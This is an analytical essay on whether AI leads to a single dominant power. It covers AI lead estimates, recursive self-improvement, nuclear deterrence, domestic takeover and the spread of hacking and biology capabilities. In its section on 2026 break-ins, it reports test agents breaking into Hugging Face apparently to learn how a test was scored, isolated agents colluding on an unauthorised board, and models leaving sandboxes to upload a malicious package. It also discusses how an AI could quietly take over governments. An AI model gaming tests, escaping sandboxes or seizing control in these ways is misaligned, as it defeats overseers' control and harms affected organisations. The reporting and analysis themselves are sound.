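Richard Ngo, a researcher who has worked at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, suspects that unipolarity seems natural partly because centralised solutions are easier to imagine. Forecasters can easily leave out a world with a dozen armed powers, hundreds of companies and shifting alliances because it is harder to describe than a single world authority.

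In 1961 the ecologist G. Evelyn Hutchinson asked why so many species of plankton live in the same water, when theory predicted that competition for a few nutrients would leave only the best competitor. One common explanation is that conditions change before any species can eliminate the others. Rival states might survive for the same reason, if the lead in AI keeps changing hands and the losers of one round recover in time for the next.

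Ngo's suspicion is a good reason to ask for evidence when someone calls unipolarity inevitable, but it doesn't show that they are wrong, because people sometimes reach true conclusions for bad reasons. People who have always lived among separate states may also find it hard to imagine a world without them. The comparison with plankton fails if one competitor can change the conditions for everybody else, as people who fear a decisive strategic advantage expect.

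### Can an armed balance last?

David Matolcsi, who works at the European AI Office but writes on this in a personal capacity, asks what the world would look like if unipolarity never came. Hostile powers would keep large armies and point missiles at each other while they built better and better AI and extended their rivalry into space. No power would ever gain a large enough lead to disarm the others, or every power that did would decide not to use it. Matolcsi considers this possible but unlikely. He expects a stable unipolar order within the lifetime of people now alive, and the prospect alarms him.

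Small risks add up over time. If the balance has a 2% chance of breaking in any year, it has an 82% chance of surviving a decade but only a 36% chance of surviving 50 years. Faster technological progress could make this much worse. Rendall and colleagues quote William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who think that AI is likely to bring a century's worth of technological progress in a decade if nobody agrees to slow down. If the danger depends on how much technology changes rather than how many years pass, that decade would carry as much risk as a century, and the chance of surviving it would fall to 13%.

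The 2% is only an illustration, and the calculation assumes a constant risk. The risk may fall as rivals learn each other's habits, build safer forces and set up hotlines. Also, not every breakdown of the balance produces a winner. Europe's great powers fought many wars without any one of them conquering all the rest, and a new balance followed each war.

Matolcsi's argument is strongest if a single power, once dominant, would stay dominant forever. A balance of power could then recover from any number of crises and still end permanently the first time one side won. Loyal AI soldiers and perfect surveillance might let a ruler avoid the collapse that ended past empires. Someone who doubts that AI can make rule permanent has much less reason to expect a single power to be the final result.

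He does describe one gentler route, in which countries become so friendly that a war between great powers seems as absurd as one between France and Germany does today. He counts this as a path to unipolarity. But France and Germany still have separate governments and armies, and neither can command the other. The European Union and an American-led alliance help keep the peace between them, but their example still suggests that an armed balance can also end with several powers in place, because they lose interest in fighting.

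### A shared project that many states can stop

The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy is a 2026 proposal to build a balance of power into an institution. An international body would gather most of the world's advanced AI chips in a few secure sites, far from cities, and develop AI there. Member states would have remote off-switches for the chips. Perhaps 30% of the members could shut down a dangerous project even if the body objected. As a last resort, any state with suitable missiles could destroy a site.

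The design improves on plain sabotage in that members would see inside the project, so they would be less likely to attack because of a bad guess. It also differs from a treaty in which two governments hold all the power, since smaller countries could stop the project too. But it requires the leading powers to put their best chips under common control, which effectively makes it a comprehensive treaty. It belongs with the fourth outcome only because its members keep the means to wreck the shared project.

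With the low threshold, six countries in a body of 20 could switch off everybody's AI, or threaten to do so unless they got a larger share of the benefits. The proposal allows for a threshold above half, which would make such blackmail harder but would also let a large bloc protect a dangerous project by refusing to vote against it.

The proposal is modeled on the European Coal and Steel Community, which put the heavy industry of six countries under a joint authority. France suggested it in May 1950, and its institutions were working by the summer of 1952, which is encouragingly quick. However, the six countries were already on the same side in the Cold War, and West Germany had not yet regained full sovereignty after its defeat in the Second World War. The United States and China are rivals, and neither has defeated the other in a war.

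Under the proposal, France, Britain and other willing states would try to bring the great powers into a shared system by forming a coalition and warning that they might act against anyone who developed the most advanced AI outside it. They would start with economic pressure and could escalate to missile strikes, even against an ally. The proposal's author is unsure whether this would do more good than harm. The threats might persuade the great powers to negotiate, or convince them that they need to become stronger first.

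### What a lasting balance would need

Rival powers can keep each other in check only if they can respond before any country turns a lead in AI into dominance. Nuclear weapons may prevent such dominance, unless AI provides a way around them. Otherwise, rivals would have to catch up, steal the leader's methods or disable its project in time, and do so again with each new generation of AI. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) expect better chips and algorithms to erode any system of deterrence by sabotage. They still see some value in it, because the delay would give researchers more time to make AI safe.

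Leaders would also need a fair idea of each other's strength. They can count missiles, but nobody has a reliable way to measure software-based military power. Rendall and colleagues warn that two governments could go to war, each believing it had a good chance of winning, and that one of them might not know that hackers had already compromised its systems. Some openness about AI projects would reduce this danger, but it would also help each side choose targets and copy the other's work.

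The number of actors also matters. Small groups with little to lose are hard to deter, so the balance among states depends on keeping the most dangerous capabilities from such groups, or on defences good enough to make an attack survivable.

Finally, the rival governments would have to stay in control of their own AI. Hendrycks and colleagues worry that armies will hand one decision after another to AI, because an army that waits for human approval will lose to one that doesn't. Several powers could deter each other for decades while the people in each had less and less say over what its AI did.

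## Could one actor's lead defeat nuclear-armed rivals?

Anyone who wanted to take over the world with AI would first have to get far enough ahead of every rival, then turn that lead into power over countries that can retaliate with nuclear weapons. At the end of 2026 the United States is ahead, and published estimates put China two to nine months behind.

### How far behind China is

The most careful of these estimates comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strongest Chinese model it had examined, and concluded that the model trailed the American frontier by about eight months (CAISI, 2026). The model performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

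The testers estimate each model's ability and each task's difficulty from which models solved which tasks. On this scale, V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.5, OpenAI's newest model at the time, scored 1,260. Every 200 points triple the odds of solving a given task, so GPT-5.5's odds were about twelve times V4's.

The gap varied a lot by subject. In one mathematics competition, V4 got 97% of the answers right and GPT-5.5 got all of them. On difficult hacking challenges, V4 scored an estimated 32% and GPT-5.5 scored 71%. On rewriting software in another programming language, the scores were 44% and 78%. Hacking and programming matter more to a military rival than competition mathematics does, so an average across subjects may understate the American lead in militarily useful skills.

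DeepSeek's published scores made V4 look only two months behind. CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results and kept some private, so developers could not have trained on those. That makes its figure more believable, although it comes from a government with a stake in the answer. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, DeepSeek itself admitted in its technical paper to being three to six months behind, while other estimates put the American lead at about seven.

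Another Chinese company, Moonshot, released a much larger model, Kimi K3, in July. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reported that, of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19. By October the state newspaper China Daily put the performance gap with the US at around 3%, the lowest on record (*China narrowing AI gap with US*, 2026). That percentage is hard to convert into a lead in months, because two models with nearly the same average score can differ greatly on the hardest tasks. The German broadcaster DW says China has gone from as much as five years behind to a few months behind. But the gap may have stopped closing. In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) warned of a lag of up to nine months, citing export controls on chips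 and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers).

The leading American companies are much closer to each other. Anthropic and OpenAI both announced models with large gains in April 2026. But outsiders can only compare what companies make public. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who points out that companies have stronger models in-house and run them with perhaps 10,000 times as much computing power as an ordinary customer gets. A company could therefore be further ahead of its rivals, or of its own government, than public tests show.

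### What eight months is worth

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, offers a more concrete way to describe a lead. It measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. In January, METR (2026) estimated that time horizons had doubled about every 131 days, or 4.3 months, since 2023. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

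At the November rate, eight months contain 8 ÷ 3.6, or about 2.2, doublings. Since 2 to the power of 2.2 is roughly 4.7, the leader's models can do tasks about 4.7 times as long. When an American model can finish a 40-hour job half the time, a Chinese one can finish a job of about eight and a half hours equally often. The other estimates of the gap give these results:

| Source of the estimate | China's lag in months | Doublings | Leader's tasks are longer by a factor of |
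|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's published scores | 2 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| DeepSeek's technical paper | 3 to 6 | 0.8 to 1.7 | 1.8 to 3.2 |
| Estimates reported by CFR | 7 | 1.9 | 3.8 |
| CAISI | 8 | 2.2 | 4.7 |
| Ahmed | up to 9 | up to 2.5 | up to 5.7 |

The calculation assumes that Chinese models trail the American curve by a fixed time. With January's longer doubling time, an eight-month lag would give a factor of 3.6 instead of 4.7.

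METR's estimate of the doubling time is more robust than its estimates of the time horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, LessWrong contributor ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with more realistic uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time never changed by as much as 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. He could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which could bias the results.

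A 4.7-fold increase in the length of tasks a model can handle can reflect a small or a large improvement in capability, depending on the starting length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Progress from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than progress from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

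Most of METR's tasks also have answers that a computer can check, and much real work does not. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations from METR's chart with data from inside OpenAI and Google. According to the extrapolation, the best model in September should complete tasks that take a person 26.7 hours 80% of the time. That is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's of about 9 minutes. Naam considers the objections that some of the tasks employees set may have been impossible and that Anthropic's models may be better than either company's. Even so, a hundredfold difference is a strong reason not to treat a lead on METR's chart as a lead in everything.

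Nobody knows how much military strength an actor gains when its AI models can work alone for longer. A model that can work alone for a week might find software flaws that a one-day model would miss, which could help spies a great deal. It would be less help to a navy that lacks shipyards. Leopold Aschenbrenner thinks a lead in superintelligence could be decisive if it lasted one to three years, or a few months in the middle of a fast intelligence explosion. Today's lead is less than a year, so his argument depends on a fast intelligence explosion.

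### Whether the lead could suddenly grow

A lead of a given length gives a larger advantage when progress is faster. If time horizons doubled every 1.8 months, an eight-month lead would let the leader's AI handle tasks 22 times as long as its rivals' AI could, instead of 4.7 times as long.

The best evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small METR team spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. The team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Its central estimate was a 1.9-fold speed-up (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).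 The team guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it.

The figure is uncertain. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. One explanation is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make the later improvement look faster than it was. Anthropic also blacked out most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers, so readers cannot check part of the conclusion.

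METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that Anthropic's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed the threshold the company had set as an early warning of automated research. Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI without human help, less than a year away. He also reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

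An explosion requires each improvement to bring the next one sooner, even though the easy ideas run out first, so research that goes twice as fast is not enough. Researchers at Forethought measure this with r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total amount of research ever done doubles. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, so that software twice as efficient means twice as many AI researchers. Each further doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. If r is 2, each doubling takes 71% as long as the last, and progress accelerates until it hits some other limit. If r is 1, the pace stays constant. If r is one half, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, so progress slows and the explosion ends.

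Nobody can measure r directly for AI that does not exist yet. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought guessed in 2025 that full automation of AI research had about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten. If AI progressed at three times the ordinary pace, an eight-month lead would equal two years of ordinary progress, which is within the range Aschenbrenner considers decisive. At ten times the ordinary pace, it would equal nearly seven years.

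Sceptics reply that researchers need experiments as well as ideas, and experiments need chips. If a project spends half its time waiting for training runs, even researchers who think instantly can only double its speed. People who expect an intelligence explosion think that cleverer researchers would run fewer and smaller experiments and learn more from each. They may be right up to a point, but the value of some methods only becomes clear at full scale.

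AI's weak judgement could also slow progress. In METR's November tests, models designed new evaluations for AI systems, and METR's staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Companies improve their models mostly through training that rewards answers a computer can check, and it is hard to check quickly whether somebody chose a good research direction. If people still have to make those choices, they will limit the pace, although a few good researchers directing very many AI systems could still go much faster than today's laboratories.

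The evidence so far supports an acceleration that may continue. Whether it becomes an explosion depends on whether r is above or below 1 once people no longer do the research, and the evidence doesn't settle that. An explosion would not necessarily keep the leader ahead. The follower would automate its own research some months later and would catch up if the leader had run short of chips by then, though theft could close the gap sooner.

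### Outgrowing everyone else

Davidson has also examined a slower route to dominance, in which one country outgrows the rest of the world. Under ordinary growth, two economies that expand at the same rate keep the same relative size. But if robots build more robots while AI improves the designs, growth might speed up as an economy gets bigger. A country that started ahead would then keep increasing its lead without attacking anybody.

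If two economies start at the same size and one grows at 30% a year while the other grows at 5%, the first will be about 8.5 times as large as the second after ten years. It could then outspend its rival on everything, including weapons.

A decade also gives rivals time to copy the technology, buy it or build their own robots. The route works best if the leader can keep both its AI and its robots to itself, but a country that wants to get rich from them has a strong reason to sell them. A lead in AI models doesn't guarantee a lead in growth either, because physical growth needs factories and power stations, and China is strong in both. Economic size may also no longer determine which countries can conquer others.

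### Why nuclear weapons block conquest

The political scientist James Fearon argues in the essays from Perry World House and RAND that AGI will not undo what nuclear weapons did to international politics. He borrows the strategist Thomas Schelling's point that until 1945 a country had to beat its enemy's army before it could destroy the enemy's cities, whereas a country with nuclear weapons can destroy them even while losing the war. It needs only a second-strike force, meaning that enough of its weapons would survive a surprise attack for it to hit back.

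North Korea shows that nuclear weapons let even a small, poor country deter a much stronger one. Its population is 7% of America's and its economy is tiny, so before the nuclear age it would have needed a strong ally to resist a determined major power. Today no one can safely invade it. America's thousands of extra warheads have not noticeably helped it coerce the regime, even into stopping its weapons programme. Fearon argues that this would still be true if AI made the United States ten times richer.

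He compares conflicts before the bomb to wrestling matches, which the stronger side usually won, and conflicts between nuclear powers to auctions. Each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the one that cares more about the outcome may win even if its army is weaker. A government facing the end of its rule would accept a very high risk. An actor with superior AI who ordered every other government to close its programme would start this kind of auction.

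### The proposed ways around retaliation

To escape retaliation, the leading actor would have to destroy or disable nearly all of its rival's nuclear weapons at once, or stop the rest from reaching their targets. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could do both.

Submarines at sea and missile launchers on trucks are the hardest weapons to find. Suppose a country has 100 hidden weapons and an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each. If the chances are independent, the attacker has only a 37% chance of destroying them all. For a 90% chance, it would need about a 99.9% chance against each weapon. In practice, failures would be linked, since one wrong assumption by the attacker about how sound travels under water could leave a whole fleet intact. A single surviving submarine can carry dozens of warheads.

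Better sensors and software would help an attacker find a rival's nuclear weapons, but Fearon doubts that any AI could make the odds of success good enough. Such an attack involves many thousands of steps, and nobody can rehearse it against the real enemy. Even a superintelligence would have to rely on simulations without knowing which of their assumptions were wrong. The defender can add decoys, keep bombers in the air or move submarines into an inland lake such as Baikal or Superior, out of reach of foreign navies. Edward Geist of RAND goes further and argues that combining so many uncertain sensor readings may be beyond any computer, even a quantum one. But such limits usually apply to exact solutions, and an attacker might settle for an approximate one.

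A cyberattack on the command system could stop a country from giving the order to fire. Fearon thinks the effect would be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the system came back. Nuclear forces already keep much of their equipment off outside networks, and they could isolate it further or fall back on printed code tables. His argument is weakest if AI can manipulate or blackmail the people who run the system. He says he does not know what could be done about an AI able to brainwash officers or leaders, and that nuclear weapons might not be among the five biggest problems in such a world.

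A simpler problem with missile defence is that attackers can get around it. New missiles can change course unpredictably, and decoys are cheaper than interceptors. Bombs can also be delivered without missiles. Russia has been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, apparently in part because the United States left the treaty that limited missile defences. A country facing nearly perfect missile defences might smuggle small bombs into its rival's territory in advance, as traffickers smuggle drugs.

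Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani came to a similar view in Foreign Affairs in 2025, where they expect AI to put some pressure on nuclear forces but think mutually assured destruction will probably hold. Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND had earlier listed sudden "wonder weapons" and a shift in the global balance of power as two of the five hard problems AGI poses for national security. Fearon considers neither likely enough to justify an intense arms race or a pre-emptive attack, and he is more worried about what small groups could do.

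Fearon's argument is limited, as he partly concedes, because he reasons from physics and present-day engineering. Someone who credits superintelligence with unknown powers can always propose another threat. Fearon thinks such speculation makes it impossible to discuss policy. That is a good reason not to plan around such threats, but it doesn't prove that a century of research compressed into a decade would find nothing important.

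A more practical worry is that nearly every countermeasure works only if the defender knows it needs one and has time to build it. A government that discovered its submarines could be detected could not replace them in a year. It might instead spread its weapons more widely, or prepare to launch them at the first warning of an attack, which would restore deterrence but greatly increase the risk of war by mistake. Fearon thinks a deliberate first strike is unlikely even if it becomes more likely to succeed, because few leaders would think the gain worth the risk. He finds it more plausible that two governments in a crisis would each fear that the other was about to strike first.

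The leader in AI could gain a lot without defeating a nuclear power. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, and the rest either rely on allies or have no nuclear protection. Azerbaijan's early use of drones helped it conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. Superior AI could similarly let a country seize land that a nuclear power cares about but would not risk its cities for. China might use better targeting to disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. Fearon guesses, however, that AI will favour defenders overall, because attackers have to cross open ground to capture territory. The leader's gains would change borders and alliances but fall well short of a decisive strategic advantage.

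### From designs to arsenals

Even a flawless plan for beating a nuclear power would need hardware that nobody has built yet. Someone would have to build factories to produce it, and then an army would have to learn to use it. Fearon points out that each stage involves thousands of decisions by people who want different things. He suspects that the biggest military advantage will go to whoever uses AI to make their arms industry far more productive, and that this will depend more on how well a society is organised than on the AI. His fellow contributor Karl Mueller of RAND assumed that building AGI into major economies and armies would take more than a few years after it arrives. Mueller also expected AGI no earlier than the 2030s, which now looks cautious, but the delay in adopting it would matter whenever it arrived.

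The AI industry is already short of physical resources. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, Ferguson (2026) lists what he sees as the constraints on the race, including chip factories, the machines that print chips, electricity and the electricians to build data centres. Capital markets may have to provide up to $9 trillion in five years. In 2025, local opposition blocked or delayed at least 48 American data centre projects worth $156 billion. A superintelligence could plan around some of these shortages, but it would have to start with existing power stations and workers.

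China starts from a stronger position in this part of the contest. It produces nearly 30% of the world's manufactured goods by value, against about 17% for the United States, and builds more than half of the world's merchant ships. If AI makes good designs plentiful, factories become the scarce resource, and the country with more of them benefits most. If the United States needed three years to turn a new design into an arsenal and China began eight months later, China would have to build only about 29% faster to finish at the same time.

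America has industrial allies in Japan, South Korea and Europe, and its companies have more and better AI chips. Robots that build robots might cut the three years to a few months, which would make an eight-month head start far more valuable. But a build-up on that scale would be hard to hide. Rivals would see the new factories by satellite and have time to reinforce their forces or sabotage the project. Cyberattacks need the least construction, so they are the most likely way for a short lead to do harm. On their own they can paralyse a country for a while, but they don't give anyone lasting control of it.

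### A takeover at home

Nuclear weapons don't protect against a takeover from within. Parliament can't threaten to bomb the capital if the president uses loyal AI to stay in office, and citizens can't retaliate against a company that has taken over the ministries. Whoever wins also gains control of the country's nuclear arsenal, which then protects them from foreign intervention.

A faction inside a leading AI company needs a lead over the people in its own country who could stop it. It does not need one over China, or even over rival companies, if it can act before they notice. Factories also matter less, because if a government has already given AI control of its army and civil service, the faction can capture those systems instead of building its own.

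Foreign nuclear powers would remain as hard to conquer as before. If AI makes coups easier but leaves nuclear deterrence intact, the result could be several countries, each under the permanent control of a few people or an AI, and none able to overthrow the others. Deterrence would not stop an AI that had quietly taken over more than one nuclear-armed government, because it would not need to fight them.

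## How fast do dangerous capabilities spread, and can states still keep order?

Nuclear deterrence does little against a gang or a lone attacker whom nobody can find. People who expect an arms race to weaken states claim that dangerous capabilities spread quickly and that small groups could use them to do more harm than a state can contain. By late 2026 there was good evidence for the first claim and much less for the second.

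### How far open models trail

Small groups can get a capability fastest by downloading an open-weight model, so researchers measure how long open models take to match closed ones, which companies keep on their own servers. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compares models using an index that combines the results of many tests. For each day from January to late May 2026, it measured how far back it had to go to find a leading closed model that was not clearly better than that day's best open model. The lag averaged four months, compared with the three months it had found for 2023 to October 2025.

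Epoch AI's rule was generous, counting an open model as caught up if it came out ahead in just 5% of simulated reruns of the data. When Epoch required the open model to have the higher score outright, the lag rose to six months. The average score gap of 8 points suggests a similar lag of about seven months, because Epoch found that the leading score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first models trained to reason through a problem before answering appeared.

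Private tests probably show more accurately how far open models lag, because developers can't train on them. *How far behind are open models?* compares nine public tests with eight private ones and finds that the lag is about four months longer on the private tests.

Hacking is worth measuring separately because it is among current models' most dangerous skills. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which covers 70 short hacking tasks and some longer attacks on simulated company networks. One of those attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The best open model in these tests was GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a later figure for its successor, GLM-5.3.

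| Measurement | Open models' lag in months |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general index, generous rule | 4 |
| Epoch AI, general index, strict rule | 6 |
| *How far behind are open models?*, public tests | 4 to 6 |
| *How far behind are open models?*, private tests | 8 to 10 |
| AISI, short hacking tasks | 4 |
| AISI, simulated network attacks | just under 7 |
| Epoch AI, hacking index, October 2026 | 6 to 7 |

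AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so its figures suggest the gap in hacking has narrowed. But in April 2026 two closed models made some of the largest jumps in hacking skill AISI had ever seen, and nobody yet knew how long open models would take to match them. A lag in months measures only how old a closed model is when an open model matches it. In June, according to *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026), GLM-5.2 matched a closed model only 3.4 months older. Yet it scored 51 on an index where the best closed model scored 60.

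A group that downloads a model still needs a machine to run it. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that a single gaming chip costing less than $2,500 could run models as good as the best of 6 to 12 months earlier, though it warned that small models are often tuned to the tests and may be further behind in real use. If the trend holds, Epoch AI expects anything AI can do today to become very cheap soon. Running an open model also costs less than paying for a closed one. One long attempt at a simulated network attack cost AISI about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, although the DeepSeek model did not get as far. The open models' safeguards hardly slowed the testers.

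Many of the best open models are Chinese, so Beijing could do more than most governments to slow their spread. In October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models and agents. But the draft exempts technology already public through open releases or papers and promises simpler licensing for other open-source exports, so it would do little to keep open models from small groups. American policy has a similar gap. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes a new voluntary White House framework for reviewing the hacking capabilities of some closed models. The framework reportedly does not yet cover open models.

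### What a capability costs a few years later

If companies stopped publishing their models, a group would have to steal one or train its own. The cost of training would then matter much more than how far open models lag behind closed ones.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale. It measures how much scores rose with training compute within three families of Meta's Llama models, each built to one recipe, and attributes the rest of the improvement among leading models to better algorithms and data. It estimates that the compute needed to reach a given score falls about sixfold a year, or ninefold when the calculation uses the most efficient models instead of the highest-scoring ones. Both numbers are very uncertain because the results differed between the three Llama families, and the full range for the sixfold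 estimate runs from no improvement to fiftyfold.

Anthropic has since given some support to the view that algorithms matter a lot. Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some among the best in the world, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Outsiders had usually guessed higher. His colleague Sam McCandlish concluded that a legal threshold of 10²⁶ would miss some very capable models, and the Chinese news site Ifeng (2026) reports that Anthropic now recommends 10²⁵. However, a commenter replying to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, points out that Anthropic's strongest models may well be exceptions that took more than 10²⁶.

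Suppose a capability costs $100 million to train today and the price of computing stays the same. With a sixfold fall each year, the cost after t years is $100 million divided by 6 to the power of t. It reaches $100,000 when 6 to the power of t equals 1,000, which takes about 3.9 years. Other rates give very different answers:

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Where the rate comes from | Years from $100 million to $100,000 |
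|---|---|---|
| 1.9-fold | Small experiments with public methods, 2019–2025 | 11 |
| 3-fold | The estimate that MIRI's treaty drafters cite | 6.3 |
| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues, main estimate | 3.9 |
| 9-fold | Ho and colleagues, most efficient models | 3.1 |
| 50-fold | Ho and colleagues, top of the range | 1.8 |

The slowest rate comes from Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They trained small models with the public methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better model designs by a factor of 3.7. Together they cut it about 44-fold in six years, or slightly less than twofold a year. The experiments covered only the first stage of training, so they missed much recent progress.

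The small scale of the experiments may also explain part of the difference. Davidson (2026) notes in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many new methods help little in small training runs but much more in large ones. Ho and colleagues had to assume that the rate is the same at every scale. If it is lower for small runs, a group with $100,000 to spend will wait longer than the sixfold figure suggests.

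The calculation also covers only the final training run. A group would have to pay for failed attempts, find people who know how to train a model, and obtain good data, which accounted for most of the gain in Patel and Han's experiments. It would also need access to chips, whose price could fall with better manufacturing or rise in a shortage.

Developers with little compute also depend on the leading companies. Epoch AI lists three ways they keep up: they find better methods of their own, copy the leaders' innovations, or train on material that the leaders' models produce. The last two work only if another developer is ahead and lets out enough information. Costs might therefore fall more slowly if the leading companies became more secretive or if a treaty stopped them. Any fall would still make hidden training harder for inspectors to find.

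After 3.9 years at the sixfold rate, $100 million would buy the equivalent of 1,000 times as much training as it does now. So by the time a small group could afford today's capability, governments and large companies would have far better models. Those models would be a great help in defending computer networks, but less help against a biological weapon, because a virus is no less deadly when better AI exists elsewhere.

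### Break-ins and online crime

AI systems broke into real computer networks several times in 2026, and the best-known cases involved no criminals. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to learn how a test was scored. METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

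Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models had entered outside systems during hacking tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests.

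These cases show that AI can carry out a serious break-in without a skilled person directing each step. They don't show that a small group could do the same, because the developers ran some of the world's best models, and OpenAI ran a great many copies at once. But if open models stay six or seven months behind in hacking, then in early 2027 anyone could download a model roughly as skilled at it as the best models of mid-2026.

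Criminals have also used commercial models. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including health care providers and emergency services, and had sometimes demanded more than $500,000 to keep it private. Three months later the company reported that a Chinese state-backed group had used Claude to attack about 30 targets and had broken into a few of them, and that Claude did most of the work. Anthropic detected both operations and closed the accounts, which nobody could do to a criminal running an open model on private hardware.

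Some of the steps in such attacks have become very cheap. Firefox's developers publish fixes for security flaws before users receive the update. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. Users used to have some protection before the update arrived, because few people could quickly work out the flaw from the fix. Software companies may now need to deliver fixes almost as soon as they write them.

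All this makes online crime easier and probably more common, but that is far from leaving a state unable to keep order. Extorting money from 17 organisations does serious harm, and an attack on a hospital can kill patients, but neither gives the attacker control of a city or stops the police from working. A group would come closer to undermining public order if it could keep electricity or payments down for weeks. The 2026 incidents are not evidence that a small group can do this, and AISI's simulated networks had no human defenders trying to throw the attacker out.

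### What novices gained in a biology laboratory

Biology worries many people more than hacking because the effects of a single successful attack could spread around the world. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) is the best test of whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work. The study randomly assigned 153 people from the Boston area, with almost no laboratory experience, to two groups. One group could use the internet but not AI tools, while the other could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally stop dangerous requests.

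For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone for four hours each weekday on five tasks that resembled steps in making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The virus in the trial was harmless. Nobody taught the participants how to use the equipment or told them which materials to choose. The people who judged their samples did not know which participants had used AI.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), so there was no sign of an advantage. The AI group did somewhat better at growing cells, with 68.8% succeeding against 55.3%, but the difference just missed the usual standard for statistical significance. The AI group also had a higher success rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. When the researchers combined all the tasks in a later analysis, AI appeared to raise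 the chance of success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most useful source, ahead of any single AI model. Those with AI trusted it less over time, while those without it increasingly believed it would have helped. The models could explain how to grow cells but often gave wrong answers about genetic sequences, and beginners had trouble noticing these errors.

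The trial was too small to rule out an important effect. Hong and colleagues had expected nearly 19% of the internet group to finish the core tasks, but far fewer did. With so few finishing, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect even if AI had doubled the odds of success. The models used were also more than a year old by late 2026. But the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks, so a real attacker would face obstacles that the participants didn't.

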